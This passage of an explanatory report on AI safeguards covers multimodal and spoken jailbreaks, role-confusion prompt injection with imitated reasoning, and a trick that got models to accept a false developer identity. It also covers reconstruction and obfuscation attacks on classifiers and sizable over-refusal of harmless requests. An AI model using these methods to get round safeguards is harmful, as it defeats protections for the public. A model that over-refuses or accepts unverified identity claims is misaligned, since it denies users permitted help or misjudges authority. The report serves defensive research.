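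Stronger models are more consistent, but newer ones aren't always better. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to 7.3% of requests in a single modality and 11.3% of those that combined speech with images or video. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 6.8% and 27.5%.

Li and colleagues compared refusal rates for 472 harmful requests in three forms. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused 79.2% of them as typed text, 61.7% as words in an image and 10.4% as pictures of the harmful activity. Gemma-4-31B refused 94.5%, 99.5% and 89.1%, so a model can do well in all three. The images came with a neutral question asking for the steps of the activity shown. Pictures convey a request less exactly than words do, so some of the answers the models gave may have been harmless. The comparison also favours text, because Li and colleagues selected requests that models usually refuse as text.

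Whether speech or text is the weaker modality can depend on the model. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) gave two models the same prompts as text and as audio. Phi-4 gave somewhat more toxic answers to the audio prompts, and Qwen2 to the text prompts.

### The effect of a blank picture

Attaching an image can change a model's decision even when the image is blank. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent typed requests with and without a plain white image. One set of requests was harmless but sounded harmful, and the other was harmful and covered similar topics.

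| Model | Harmless requests refused, without → with image | Harmful requests answered, without → with image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |

Three of the models became much stricter. Ordinary requests on neutral topics were almost unaffected, except with Flash-Lite, which refused 14% of them instead of 1%. Flash-Lite also refused 22 points more of the harmless requests with a black image than with a white one. If people attach images more often in risky situations, that could justify some caution, but not treating two empty images differently because of their colour. Telling the three models to ignore the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase in refusals.

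Being stricter when an image is attached gives little protection against someone who knows about it, because they can type the request and leave the image out. It also hinders people who attach a picture to a harmless question about a sensitive topic. Other models are less strict when an image is attached. Pixtral 12B, an open model, answered 48% of a set of harmful requests without an image and 81% with a blank one, so an attacker would attach a blank image.

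### Guards that check each part separately

An operator can add guards to a multimodal model in three ways. Let $t$ be the text of a request and $i$ the image, and let each check return "block" or "allow".

- A text-only guard computes $c(t)$ and ignores the image.
- Separate guards compute $c_T(t)$ and $c_I(i)$, and the system blocks the request if either one says "block".
- A joint guard computes $c(t,i)$ from both parts together.

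A text-only guard misses any request whose harmful part is in the image. Separate guards can catch a harmful image, but they fail when each part is harmless alone. Suppose users may send one of two photographs with one of two questions:

| Question | Photo of a loaf of bread | Photo of a labelled explosive |
|---|---|---|
| "What is this?" | Harmless | Harmless |
| "How do I make this at home?" | Harmless | Harmful |

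Guards that check the question and the photograph separately can stop the harmful combination only by blocking the second question, which bakers also ask, or the second photograph, which a museum visitor might send. Adding the two guards' risk scores would solve this case. But if each question were harmful with a different photograph, no cutoff on the sum could separate the harmful pairs from the harmless ones, because the two harmful pairs' scores would add up to the same total as the two harmless pairs' scores.

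Researchers have built tests in which the harm comes from the combination of text and image. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses one called SIUO, in which the text and image are each safe but can together lead to an unsafe answer. *UniSAFE* (2026) includes requests that put one part of a harmful instruction in the image and the rest in the text. The harm can also depend on what the user wants done with the image. *COMIC* (2026) gives the example of an image that looks harmless until the user asks the model to extract or translate a particular piece of text in it.

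### SpeechJBB

A spoken request can change both the modality and the language. In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) built a test set from 100 harmful requests and 100 similar harmless ones. They translated these from English into French, German, Italian and Spanish, and used GPT-4o to make code-switched versions for all ten pairs of languages. A synthetic voice then read everything aloud.

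One person checked the prompts and recordings. They had grown up with German, English and Italian and spoke Spanish and French at an advanced level, so "native speaker" is strictly accurate for only the first three.

Nine models received the spoken requests, and GPT-4.1 sorted their answers into refusals, jailbreaks and *deflections*, which are off-topic answers. Two native speakers of English, German and Italian checked 180 of these labels. They agreed with GPT-4.1 85% of the time and with each other 86.7% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether an answer was a deflection or a jailbreak.

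The table shows the share of harmful requests that led to a jailbreak. The last two columns average over all languages and pairs. "Pseudo-words" are invented words that sound plausible but mean nothing.

| Model | One language | English and another | Two others | All | All, with 50% pseudo-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.7% | 2.6% | 7.9% | 4.8% | 8.5% |
| Gemma 3n | 4.6% | 3.8% | 14.2% | 8.2% | 17.7% |
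| Qwen3-Omni | 5.2% | 7.3% | 12.3% | 8.6% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 6.8% | 7.8% | 16.8% | 11.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 8.8% | 10.8% | 15.7% | 12.1% | 19.5% |
| SALMoNN | 24.8% | 19.5% | 10.7% | 17.7% | 9.1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 23.6% | 24.0% | 27.8% | 25.4% | 30.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 24.2% | 29.8% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 44.7% |
| Voxtral | 46.8% | 47.8% | 49.8% | 48.3% | 55.1% |
| Mean | 16.4% | 17.0% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 24.6% |

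Mixing English with another language made little difference on average, and three of the nine models became slightly safer. Mixing two non-English languages raised the jailbreak rate in eight models. Part of that rise may come from leaving out English, usually the safest language, which the first column includes and the third doesn't. But that can't explain the whole rise, because even if every English attack had failed, the other four languages would have averaged 20.5%, slightly below the third column's 20.9%.

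Adding pseudo-words near the words that signalled harm, while keeping all the original words, raised the average jailbreak rate from 18.4% to 20.3% when the number of pseudo-words was 10% of the original request's length, to 22.5% at 30%, and to 24.6% at 50%. Models rarely interpreted the pseudo-words as anything harmful. At the 10% level, they most often replaced the pseudo-words with real words.

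### Did the models understand the speech?

Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that these failures come from poor safety training, not poor comprehension. Their best evidence comes from harmless requests. The models carried out 70.9% of these when the speech was in a single language but only 55.7% when it mixed two languages other than English, and deflections rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. Comprehension was therefore worse for mixed speech. That alone should also have led to fewer harmful answers, but the models gave more.

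They also tested each model on spoken arithmetic, transcription and identifying the topic of a recording. Voxtral solved 72.9% of the arithmetic problems and came second at identifying topics, but it had the highest jailbreak rate. Gemma 4 scored 95.3% on transcription and had the second-highest jailbreak rate. Good comprehension therefore doesn't guarantee safety. But these tests used one language at a time, so they don't measure how well the models understood mixed speech.

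A model could also understand the topic of a request but miss the word that makes it harmful. Its on-topic answer might then count as a jailbreak, even though the cause was partly a failure to understand. Ceccatelli and colleagues suggest that pseudo-words work by stopping models from recognising the critical words while leaving enough context to answer. If so, failures of understanding and failures of alignment are harder to separate than their conclusion implies.

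SpeechJBB has no typed version of the requests, so it can't show whether speech was less safe than text. It uses a single synthetic voice without background noise, and all five languages are European and have plenty of training data. Results could differ for real accents and less common languages.

### Converting everything to text

An operator could transcribe speech and describe images in text, then apply a text guard to the result. This is another form of normalization, and the guard can check only what the conversion preserves.

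A good transcriber keeps most of the words. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 97.8% on Ceccatelli and colleagues' transcription test. Voxtral scored 94.6% in English but 48.9% in German, so a guard given its German transcripts would often receive the wrong words. A plain transcript also omits tone of voice and background sounds, which can change what a sentence means.

A *caption*, or short description of a picture, loses much more, because whoever writes it has to choose what to mention. A caption of a kitchen might leave out the bottle label that makes the question dangerous. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) replaced images with captions in a test where the danger often lay in small visual details. Two models became no safer, and a third improved by only about 4.75%. Earlier studies had found that captions made models safer, perhaps because the harm in those studies' images was easier to describe.

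Converting images to text works better when the image contains words. Pan and colleagues tested ECSO, which checks for harmful answers and uses a text version of the image to get safer ones. It reduced MiniCPM-o's rate of harmful answers to words in images from 62.3% to 33.5%, still about twice the model's original rate for typed text.

Ceccatelli and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to turn unclear or mixed-language speech into a clear English request and confirm its intent before answering. Voxtral's jailbreak rate fell from 48.3% to 21.8%, but the share of harmless requests it carried out fell from 83.4% to 22.0%. GPT-4o's jailbreak rate fell only from 11.1% to 9.7%, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 89.3%. The harmless requests were deliberately similar to the harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. The experiment also doesn't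 show how much of the harm to performance on harmless requests came from rewriting them and how much from checking their intent.

### What a joint guard achieves

A joint guard reads the original image with the text, so it doesn't need to convert the image first. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that NVIDIA built from Gemma 3-4B, a small vision-language model. The guard reads a prompt, an image and the guarded model's answer together, and NVIDIA trained it in 12 languages.

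Singh and colleagues report *F1 scores*, which combine precision $P$ (the share of flagged inputs that are harmful) and recall $R$ (the share of harmful inputs that the guard flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Nemotron had F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.71 on two image tests, VLGuard and MM-SafetyBench, clearly better than the 0.65 and 0.61 of Llama Guard 4, an earlier joint guard. But a guard with an F1 score of 0.71 could still miss up to 45% of harmful inputs. The harmful content in MM-SafetyBench is also mainly in the picture, so a good image guard could do well on it without using the text. Singh and colleagues report no results on SIUO, where the image and the text are each harmless alone.

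The guard performed fairly evenly across languages. On prompts from PolyGuard, a multilingual text test, its F1 score ranged from 0.78 in Thai to 0.85 in English. On another test, it scored 0.71 in English and 0.72 in both Vietnamese and Russian, which weren't among its 12 training languages. All of these languages are more common in training data than Yoruba or Zulu. Singh and colleagues don't break down the image results by language. An attacker could combine an image with a language that the guard handles badly.

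Covering images made Nemotron somewhat less accurate on text. On three English text tests, it averaged 0.85 for prompts, compared with 0.89 for Qwen3Guard, which reads only text. It also wrongly flagged 6% of harmless scanned documents, four times the rate of Llama Guard 4, perhaps because forms often look like private information. But on a set of college-level questions with images, its false positive rate was 3.0%, compared with 6.1% for Llama Guard 4.

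Nemotron accepts only one image at a time and no audio or video. An operator who puts it in front of a model that accepts speech has to transcribe the speech or use a second guard for it, and a second guard that receives only the recording can't check it together with an image. *OmniGuard* (2025), which is unrelated to another guard with the same name, describes a guard that covers text, images, video and audio.

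## Can a system trust what a text says about its speaker?

Some requests are harmless from one person and dangerous from another. A security tester and an intruder may want the same program, one to check a client's network and the other to break into it. A safeguard can therefore reasonably depend on who is speaking, whereas translating or encoding a request never makes it more legitimate. But identifying the speaker is difficult. A system can rely on what the speaker claims, guess from how they write or behave, or check evidence from outside the conversation.

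### Taking the sender's word

Senders make claims about the speaker in two main ways. In *professional framing*, the sender changes who appears to be asking by claiming a job or permission that would make the request legitimate, such as being a nurse or the model's own developer. In *persona framing*, the sender changes who appears to be answering by asking the model to play a character who would comply.

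Both meet the conditions for a manipulable attribute more easily than a cipher does. An attacker can claim a false job title in one sentence, and the request stays in plain language, so the model understands it as well as before.

Claims still carry some information, because honest people often mention their jobs when these are relevant. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{honest sender})}{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{attacker})}$$

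A claim that anyone can make loses its value as evidence of honesty once a system rewards it. Suppose 20% of honest people who ask about drug overdoses say that they work in medicine, and 5% of attackers do. The claim then multiplies the odds that the sender is honest by four. But if the system becomes more lenient towards medical staff and attackers find out, nearly all attackers will make the claim. It then multiplies the odds by about 0.2, so it counts against the sender.

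### A test that the model writes and marks itself

Models often reject a bare claim of identity but can be persuaded to accept it. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2. None of the five accepted a user's unsupported claim to be one of the model's developers. The user then asked the model for ten questions that would distinguish a real developer from anyone else, answered them, and asked the model to judge the claim.

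Claude refused to write the test because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT wrote questions but said the answers could show only knowledge, and it concluded that it could not verify the user. Qwen and Mistral wrote questions, some of them about supposedly secret details, and declared the user verified. Llama also accepted the user as its developer. Abbas and Xu had prepared the answers outside the tested model, combining public documentation with detailed engineering explanations.

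Harder questions would not have fixed this. The same model wrote the questions, set the standard for a good answer and graded the responses, so the conversation contained no independent evidence about the person. The person could have obtained convincing answers to any question from leaked documents, a colleague or another model.

The false identity gained the user little. Qwen and Mistral said that the verdict gave access to no private information or extra tools and relaxed no safety rules. This is weak evidence, since a model can be wrong about its own behaviour. A better test would send the same sensitive requests before and after the verdict. The evidence from Llama is more direct, because it still refused requests for server names, internal network addresses and secret keys after accepting the false identity. It also claimed to see its host system's settings, but some of what it described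 conflicted with the actual machine. Abbas and Xu do not report how often each model would behave this way in repeated runs, so the study shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

A model's mistake about who the user is does little damage unless other software relies on it. For example, an agent might save a summary of the conversation that lists the user as a verified developer, and a later step might treat the summary as fact. Abbas and Xu did not observe this, but to prevent it they propose that only an external authenticator may change the record of who the user is. The record should include who issued the identity, how strong the proof was and when it expires, and no text from the user or the model should be able to edit those fields. Tools then use this record, the operator's policy and the requested action to decide what to allow. The proposal is close to MITRE's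 advice in CWE-807 to keep session state on the server.

### How a model tells speakers apart

A model also has to work out who wrote each passage it reads. All its input, including the operator's instructions, the user's messages, web pages and its own earlier output, arrives as one sequence of tokens. Developers divide this sequence into *roles* and mark each with *tags*, which the surrounding software inserts.

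The *system* role holds the operator's standing instructions, the *user* role holds the user's messages, and the *tool* role holds material fetched by a program, such as a web page. The model's answers have their own role, as does the reasoning that reasoning models produce before answering. Because roles differ in authority, the model should put system instructions above the user's, treat tool text as information, not commands, and act on its own reasoning.

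Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer roles largely from how a passage sounds. A sender can therefore influence the role a model infers, even though the operator's software inserts the role tags.

One attack places an imitation of the model's own reasoning in a user's message. In tests on 313 harmful requests, plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time against each of six OpenAI models. With the imitation reasoning, the success rate exceeded 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and ranged from 17% to 52% for three versions of GPT-5. OpenAI's newer models may do better. The attack also worked on agents that read web pages. Ordinary injected commands made most of these agents leak a file in 0–2% of attempts, and adding imitation reasoning raised the rate to 56–70%.

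The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. But when another model reworded the imitations to remove the typical style of the target's reasoning but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

### Measuring which role a model perceives

Ye and colleagues then built *role probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state and estimate which role it assigns to each token. Training them on ordinary conversations would not have worked, because text in user tags also sounds like a user, and a probe could learn either the tag or the style. The researchers instead took 1,250 passages of web text for each model and wrapped every passage in the tags of each of five roles. The wording was the same in every role, so only the tags could teach the probe to tell the roles apart. For a token $t$ with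 internal state $h_t$, the probe gives

$$P(\text{role} = r \mid h_t)$$

for each role $r$.

One test used a gardening conversation with gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the probe assigned the model's reasoning text an average 85% probability of being reasoning. This probability was 83% when the researchers removed all the tags and 85% when they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags. In the user-tag case, the probe assigned the same text only a 2% probability of being in the user role.

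The same thing happened to user messages in a larger test with four models and 200 real conversations. When Ye and colleagues put those messages inside tool tags, as if they came from a web page, the probability of the user role stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%.

These probabilities also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues sorted 626 jailbreak attempts by how strongly the injected text registered as the model's own reasoning. The success rate was 9% in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. In another 1,000 attempts, which tried to make an agent leak a file, they kept the command fixed and varied the text around it. The success rate rose from 2% when the command registered least strongly as the user's to 70% when it registered most strongly. Stating that the command came from the user was often enough to make it register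 more strongly, so a text's claims about its speaker can confuse a model about roles, as its style can.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning the model's internal representations. Their experiments support the weaker claim that tags push the internal state in a certain direction and style pushes it further in the same direction. The model might still keep a record of the true tag elsewhere in its state, which a probe trained on text with conflicting tags and style might find. The rewording experiment is good evidence that style helps the attack succeed, although rewording can change other things too. The probes cover only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

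### What this means for defenses that use tags

An accurate tag can still fail to protect the model. The operator supplies a reliable value of the attribute $a(x)$, but the model acts on its own estimate of that value, which the sender can influence. Preventing outsiders from writing the real tags is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

Ye and colleagues accept that training models to recognise known attacks works up to a point, but they argue that attackers can keep changing the wording and that the training has drawbacks. A model trained to discount any text resembling its reasoning may also discount its real reasoning, and one that treats every request to upload a file as suspicious will refuse some genuine requests.

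They suggest using the probes as a detector that flags text when its tag and its perceived role disagree. For example, it would flag a command on a web page if the model perceived the command as coming from the user. They have not tested this. False positives could be a problem, because many harmless pages, such as forums and customer reviews, contain text that sounds like a user's message.

### Guessing a user's age

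A system can also infer something about the speaker from behaviour over weeks or months. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the account's age, the times of day when it is active, how its use changes over time, and the age the user gave. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user discusses. A new prediction can move an account into the teenage version of ChatGPT even if the user gave an adult date of birth.

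When the system is unsure or lacks information, it applies the stricter treatment, which limits content such as graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, and material that promotes unhealthy dieting. An adult the system has misjudged can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. After a successful check, OpenAI stops predicting the user's age. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI says it never receives them.

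OpenAI's announcement and help page give no error rates. The only available figure is in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. There is no corresponding figure for adults classified as minors, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults, some of them paying subscribers, who were put in the teenage version and objected to providing a selfie to get out.

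The missing figure matters because most users are probably adults. Suppose that one account in ten belongs to a minor, and that the system misses 12% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults. It would correctly flag 8.8% of all accounts and wrongly flag another 4.5%, so about a third of the people in the teenage version would be adults.

The 12% figure also doesn't measure how the system performs against teenagers who try to mislead it. They can give a false birth date, avoid certain topics or borrow an older relative's account. The age of an account is harder to fake quickly, but the owner of an old account can give or sell it to someone else.

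The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which Common Sense Media published in October 2026, tested accounts registered to adults. None switched to the teenage version over many days of repeated testing, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The testers may not have behaved like teenagers in other respects, so the result doesn't show how often ChatGPT misses teenagers in general. But a claim to be 13 deserves more trust than a claim to be a doctor, because it leads to stricter treatment and an attacker has nothing to gain by making it. A system could act on such claims at little risk, though adults who were joking or writing in a child's voice would then have to prove their age.

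### Verified access for security work

Verifying users is useful in cybersecurity because the same work can protect a system or prepare an attack on it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced a pilot in February, gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, where the user might want to fix them or exploit them. OpenAI acknowledged that restrictions meant to prevent harm had hindered legitimate work, and it offered fewer restrictions to users who passed a check.

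By May the programme had three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out.

| Access level | Safeguards | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, default | Standard | General use, including programming |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Fewer refusals by the classifiers that screen for cybersecurity topics | Code review, malware analysis, checking that repairs work |
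| GPT-5.5-Cyber | The most permissive, with stronger verification and account controls | Authorized attacks on an organisation's own systems to test them |

Under Trusted Access, OpenAI still blocked requests to steal passwords, deploy malware or exploit other people's systems. From 1 June, individuals who used the most capable and permissive models also had to turn on sign-in that resists phishing, where a fake website tricks someone into handing over their login details. Organisations could instead confirm that their own sign-in system resisted phishing.

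OpenAI now runs the programme as Daybreak, which has two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models without the usual outside screening of cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specially for security work. By September, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak.

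OpenAI measured how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as chaining several vulnerabilities into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available under Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Removing the outside screening made almost no difference because the model itself still refused these requests. Daybreak Blue may make a larger difference to everyday defensive work, which this test did not cover.

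### What verification fixes and what it leaves

An attacker can't get an account verified by rewording a message, but verification gives attackers a reason to steal verified accounts. Someone who took over a Red account could raise the completion rate for advanced requests from 1.5% to 95%.

OpenAI therefore requires individual Daybreak users to have a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves the user's identity at sign-in. According to its current help page, OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to comply, and users who later disable the protection can lose access. Nobody can copy the secret off an eligible key, so a fake website can't collect it. The key does not protect a session already open on an infected computer. Programs that call the models directly use a different kind of key, a string of text that a thief could copy. For GPT-6 Cyber, a newer specialised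 model, OpenAI also accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list.

A verified user can still misuse the access. In its May announcement, OpenAI said that broader access would require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorized. An identity check establishes only who the user is. When a verified tester says that a client has agreed to a test, that is still only a claim. It is better evidence than an anonymous claim because OpenAI knows who made it, monitors the account and requires legal attestations. These measures may deter misuse or help OpenAI trace it, but they don't prevent a determined user from lying once.

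Security companies can sometimes check more than OpenAI can. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes partners who use the models on behalf of their customers without giving those customers access. The partner and the customer agree on the limits of the work, and the safeguards can include logs and human oversight. A partner that already works with a customer is better placed to know which systems the customer owns.

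Verification also excludes people with legitimate reasons to ask. Daybreak is not available in every region, and OpenAI rejects applicants under 18. Organisations must pass a business check through Persona before OpenAI reviews them, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

Even approved users can lose access by mistake. OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue users because of a fault in its verification process, and they had to apply again with no guarantee of approval. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes losing access without warning after more than a month, then being told they were ineligible. OpenAI has not said how many legitimate applicants it turns away, so it is hard to compare the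 harm to legitimate users with the misuse that verification prevents.

Verifying an account does not verify the other text the model reads. A security tester's agent may open a web page written by an attacker, and the tester's identity does not make the page trustworthy. The system has to track the source of each piece of text separately.

### Assigning authority outside the text

One way to avoid relying on what a text says about its speaker is to have ordinary code, not the model, decide what each source may do. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a system that gives every input a trust level, called a *ring*, based on the channel it arrives through and regardless of its wording. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web content.

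A small program called the *monitor* enforces the ranking. When the system combines inputs with rings $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the result gets the lowest of them:

$$r = \min(r_1, \dots, r_n)$$

Mixing in untrusted text can therefore lower the ring of a result but never raise it. The monitor takes the task from the highest-ranking instruction present. The model can't authorize anything, and the monitor permits an action in the outside world only if the inputs that control the action have a high enough ring.

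In Shkolnikov's example, an operator asks for a summary of information about the Sydney Opera House, including whether it offers guided tours. A web page contains the answer and an injected command to output something else. Before writing the summary, the system has the model rewrite each lower-ranking input as information without commands. This removes the command, and the summary mentions the tours and attributes the information to a web source.

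Shkolnikov proved that untrusted input cannot change the task or authorize an action. The proof checks all 8,729 combinations of inputs up to a certain size, finds no counterexample, and extends to larger cases because adding inputs can never raise the minimum. The result holds for any model, however easily it confuses roles, because the monitor never uses the model to determine authority.

The guarantee depends on the software around the model. Shkolnikov assumes that no attacker has compromised the operator, the code that labels inputs, the monitor or the program that carries out actions. The labels must also be correct. If a user pastes an attacker's email into the chat box, the attacker's words may arrive with the user's authority. A variant of the system puts users' requests and pasted data in separate rings, but this works only if the interface can tell the two apart.

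The guarantee also concerns whether an action may happen, and the information the action uses can still be false. If a user authorizes an agent to pay an invoice, blocking commands hidden in the invoice does not verify its account number. The operator would need a separate rule about where account numbers may come from.

The proof does not cover what the model writes, so Shkolnikov measured that. On new test cases, an unmodified Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters resisted 27% of injected instructions on its own and 94% with the full system. In one harmless but clear failure, the model was asked to summarise the relationship between two characters but obeyed an injected instruction and wrote a haiku. Against attackers who adapted to the defense, the resistance rate was 87%. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 70% to 95%, because there were only 30 scenarios per type of attacker.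 Across 30 cases, the share of ordinary tasks done well fell from 77% to 73%. The tests used one model and left out encoded instructions.

A smaller experiment is consistent with the findings on role confusion. Shkolnikov labeled each input with a random code that an attacker could not forge. With no defense, the model followed 27 of 36 injected commands. With the labels alone, it followed 4, and when the system rewrote the inputs to remove commands, it followed none. The labels helped, but some text still influenced the model after the system had correctly marked it as untrusted.

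The monitor, like a list of approved addresses, does little against an ordinary jailbreak, in which the answer itself is harmful. The user is allowed to make requests, so the monitor has nothing to flag, and the system still has to judge what the user is asking for.

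## What happens when safeguards apply only to certain topics?

Developers reserve their strictest safeguards for a few subjects, mainly biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Misuse in these fields could kill many people or disable essential services, and the strongest models can offer help that a malicious person couldn't get from a search engine. Anthropic calls this extra help *uplift* and gave it as the reason for the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Applying equally strict safeguards to every subject would use more computing power and cause more false positives, even though very few requests could contribute to a catastrophe.

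The topic of a request is harder to change than its language, because the harm usually depends on the topic. Instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen are about biology in any wording. But the attacker only has to change the topic the guard detects. If the guard classifies a request as a riddle or a programming exercise, and the model infers the real subject and answers, the topic is an attribute the attacker can manipulate.

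An attacker can also be open about the topic and lie about the purpose. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous biology look like ordinary research. A safeguard that tries to separate legitimate virology from weapons work has to rely partly on cues the sender controls, such as the stated goal. A rule that blocks a whole topic, such as all virology, doesn't use those cues, so it is harder to get around by lying, but it also blocks every honest virologist.

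### Harm that is visible only in the whole exchange

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* are safeguards trained on examples that a language model generates from a written set of rules, called a constitution. The 2025 version had one classifier that read the user's prompt and another that read only the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that got past this pair.

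In a *reconstruction attack*, the sender scatters the pieces of a harmful request through a longer, harmless text, such as a program's source code, and has the model put them together. The input classifier receives only fragments. In an *output obfuscation attack*, the model disguises its answer, for example with innocent names for sensitive chemicals or with metaphors. The output classifier receives this answer without the question needed to interpret it. Guards that check a question and a photograph separately have the same weakness.

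An exchange classifier assesses the prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes, each time with the whole conversation as context. It can stop the answer partway through. Seeing the question gives the classifier a much better chance of recognising what a metaphor stands for. It also gets a second opportunity to catch a scattered request, because the model often reassembles the pieces in its answer, and the result tends to resemble the ciphers that the classifier has learned to block. Cunningham and colleagues built the exchange classifier by giving an input classifier the answers as well, which didn't require a new training method.

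### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

To compare the two designs, Anthropic offered outside testers up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign, to look for *universal jailbreaks*, methods that work on most harmful questions in a field. The eight target questions covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of key points, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as much as one from a model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues called a method a *high-risk vulnerability* if it produced harmful answers to more than five of the questions.

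The testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the system with separate classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, so the rate per query roughly halved. Four of the 13 methods worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, by the testers' estimates. One of the two methods that beat the exchange classifier also worked on all eight and took 100 hours to find.

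These counts are too small to be conclusive. At the older system's rate, the testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, rather than the two they found. If the two systems were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about one time in four. The number of queries also measures effort only roughly, since one tester may send thousands of slight variations while another thinks for a week. The rates may not be directly comparable either, because the older system received three times as many queries and vulnerabilities may become easier or harder to find as testing goes on.

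The systems also used different models, with the separate classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier guarding Claude Opus 4. A more capable model may decode more disguised requests, which would help attackers, but it may also refuse more reliably. Cunningham and colleagues expect the difference to matter little, because earlier research found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers.

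The size of the classifier that checks the answers may matter more than whether it reads the question and answer together. The older system used a small model, while the exchange classifier was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, which made the system about 50% more expensive to run. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the stronger model.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

Disguising a request also makes the model worse at answering it. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice science exam. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly in plain text, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another, both of which scatter the question and disguise the answer. In the notation for the general form, a disguise may raise the guard's miss rate $m(v)$, but it lowers $u(v)$, the chance of a usable answer.

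Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Opus 4 scored 49 points above that in plain text but only 7 points above it under the more damaging attack. Someone who used that attack to get a long set of instructions would probably get many wrong steps and not know which ones they were.

The other attack left the model 24 points above guessing, about half its original advantage. Attackers can choose their method, so the disguise that reduces the model's ability least matters more than the average one. Cunningham and colleagues take the wide gap between the two results as a sign that attackers could develop methods that reduce it even less. The loss may also shrink as models improve. GPT-4o, for example, could write a cipher that GPT-4 had not handled reliably. Even half the advantage of a very capable model may be more than a weaker model offers without any disguise.

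Neither attack used a disguise, such as a metaphor, that makes sense only alongside the question, so the test doesn't measure how much that kind of disguise reduces the model's ability. A multiple-choice exam is also an imperfect stand-in for a weapons project, where the attacker needs a long answer but can ask again about the parts that seem wrong.

### A cheap check that decides whether to run an expensive one

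Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the exchange classifier by using a two-stage *cascade*. A small classifier, about a third of the size of the main one, scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the main classifier, which is the only one that can block it. The threshold can be low because a false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computing time.

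If running the main classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the small classifier in the cascade takes about 0.33 units. The main one takes another 0.10 because it receives only about 10% of the traffic, which brings the total to 0.43. Newer models and better engineering reduced compute further, and the complete cascade used less than a fifth as much as the original exchange classifier.

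The cascade is itself a conditional defense. The attribute is whether the small classifier finds an exchange suspicious. If it does, the exchange gets a careful check, and otherwise it gets no further check at all. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the shares of harmful exchanges that the small and main classifiers would each catch. If their mistakes are independent, the cascade catches

$$r = r_1 r_2$$

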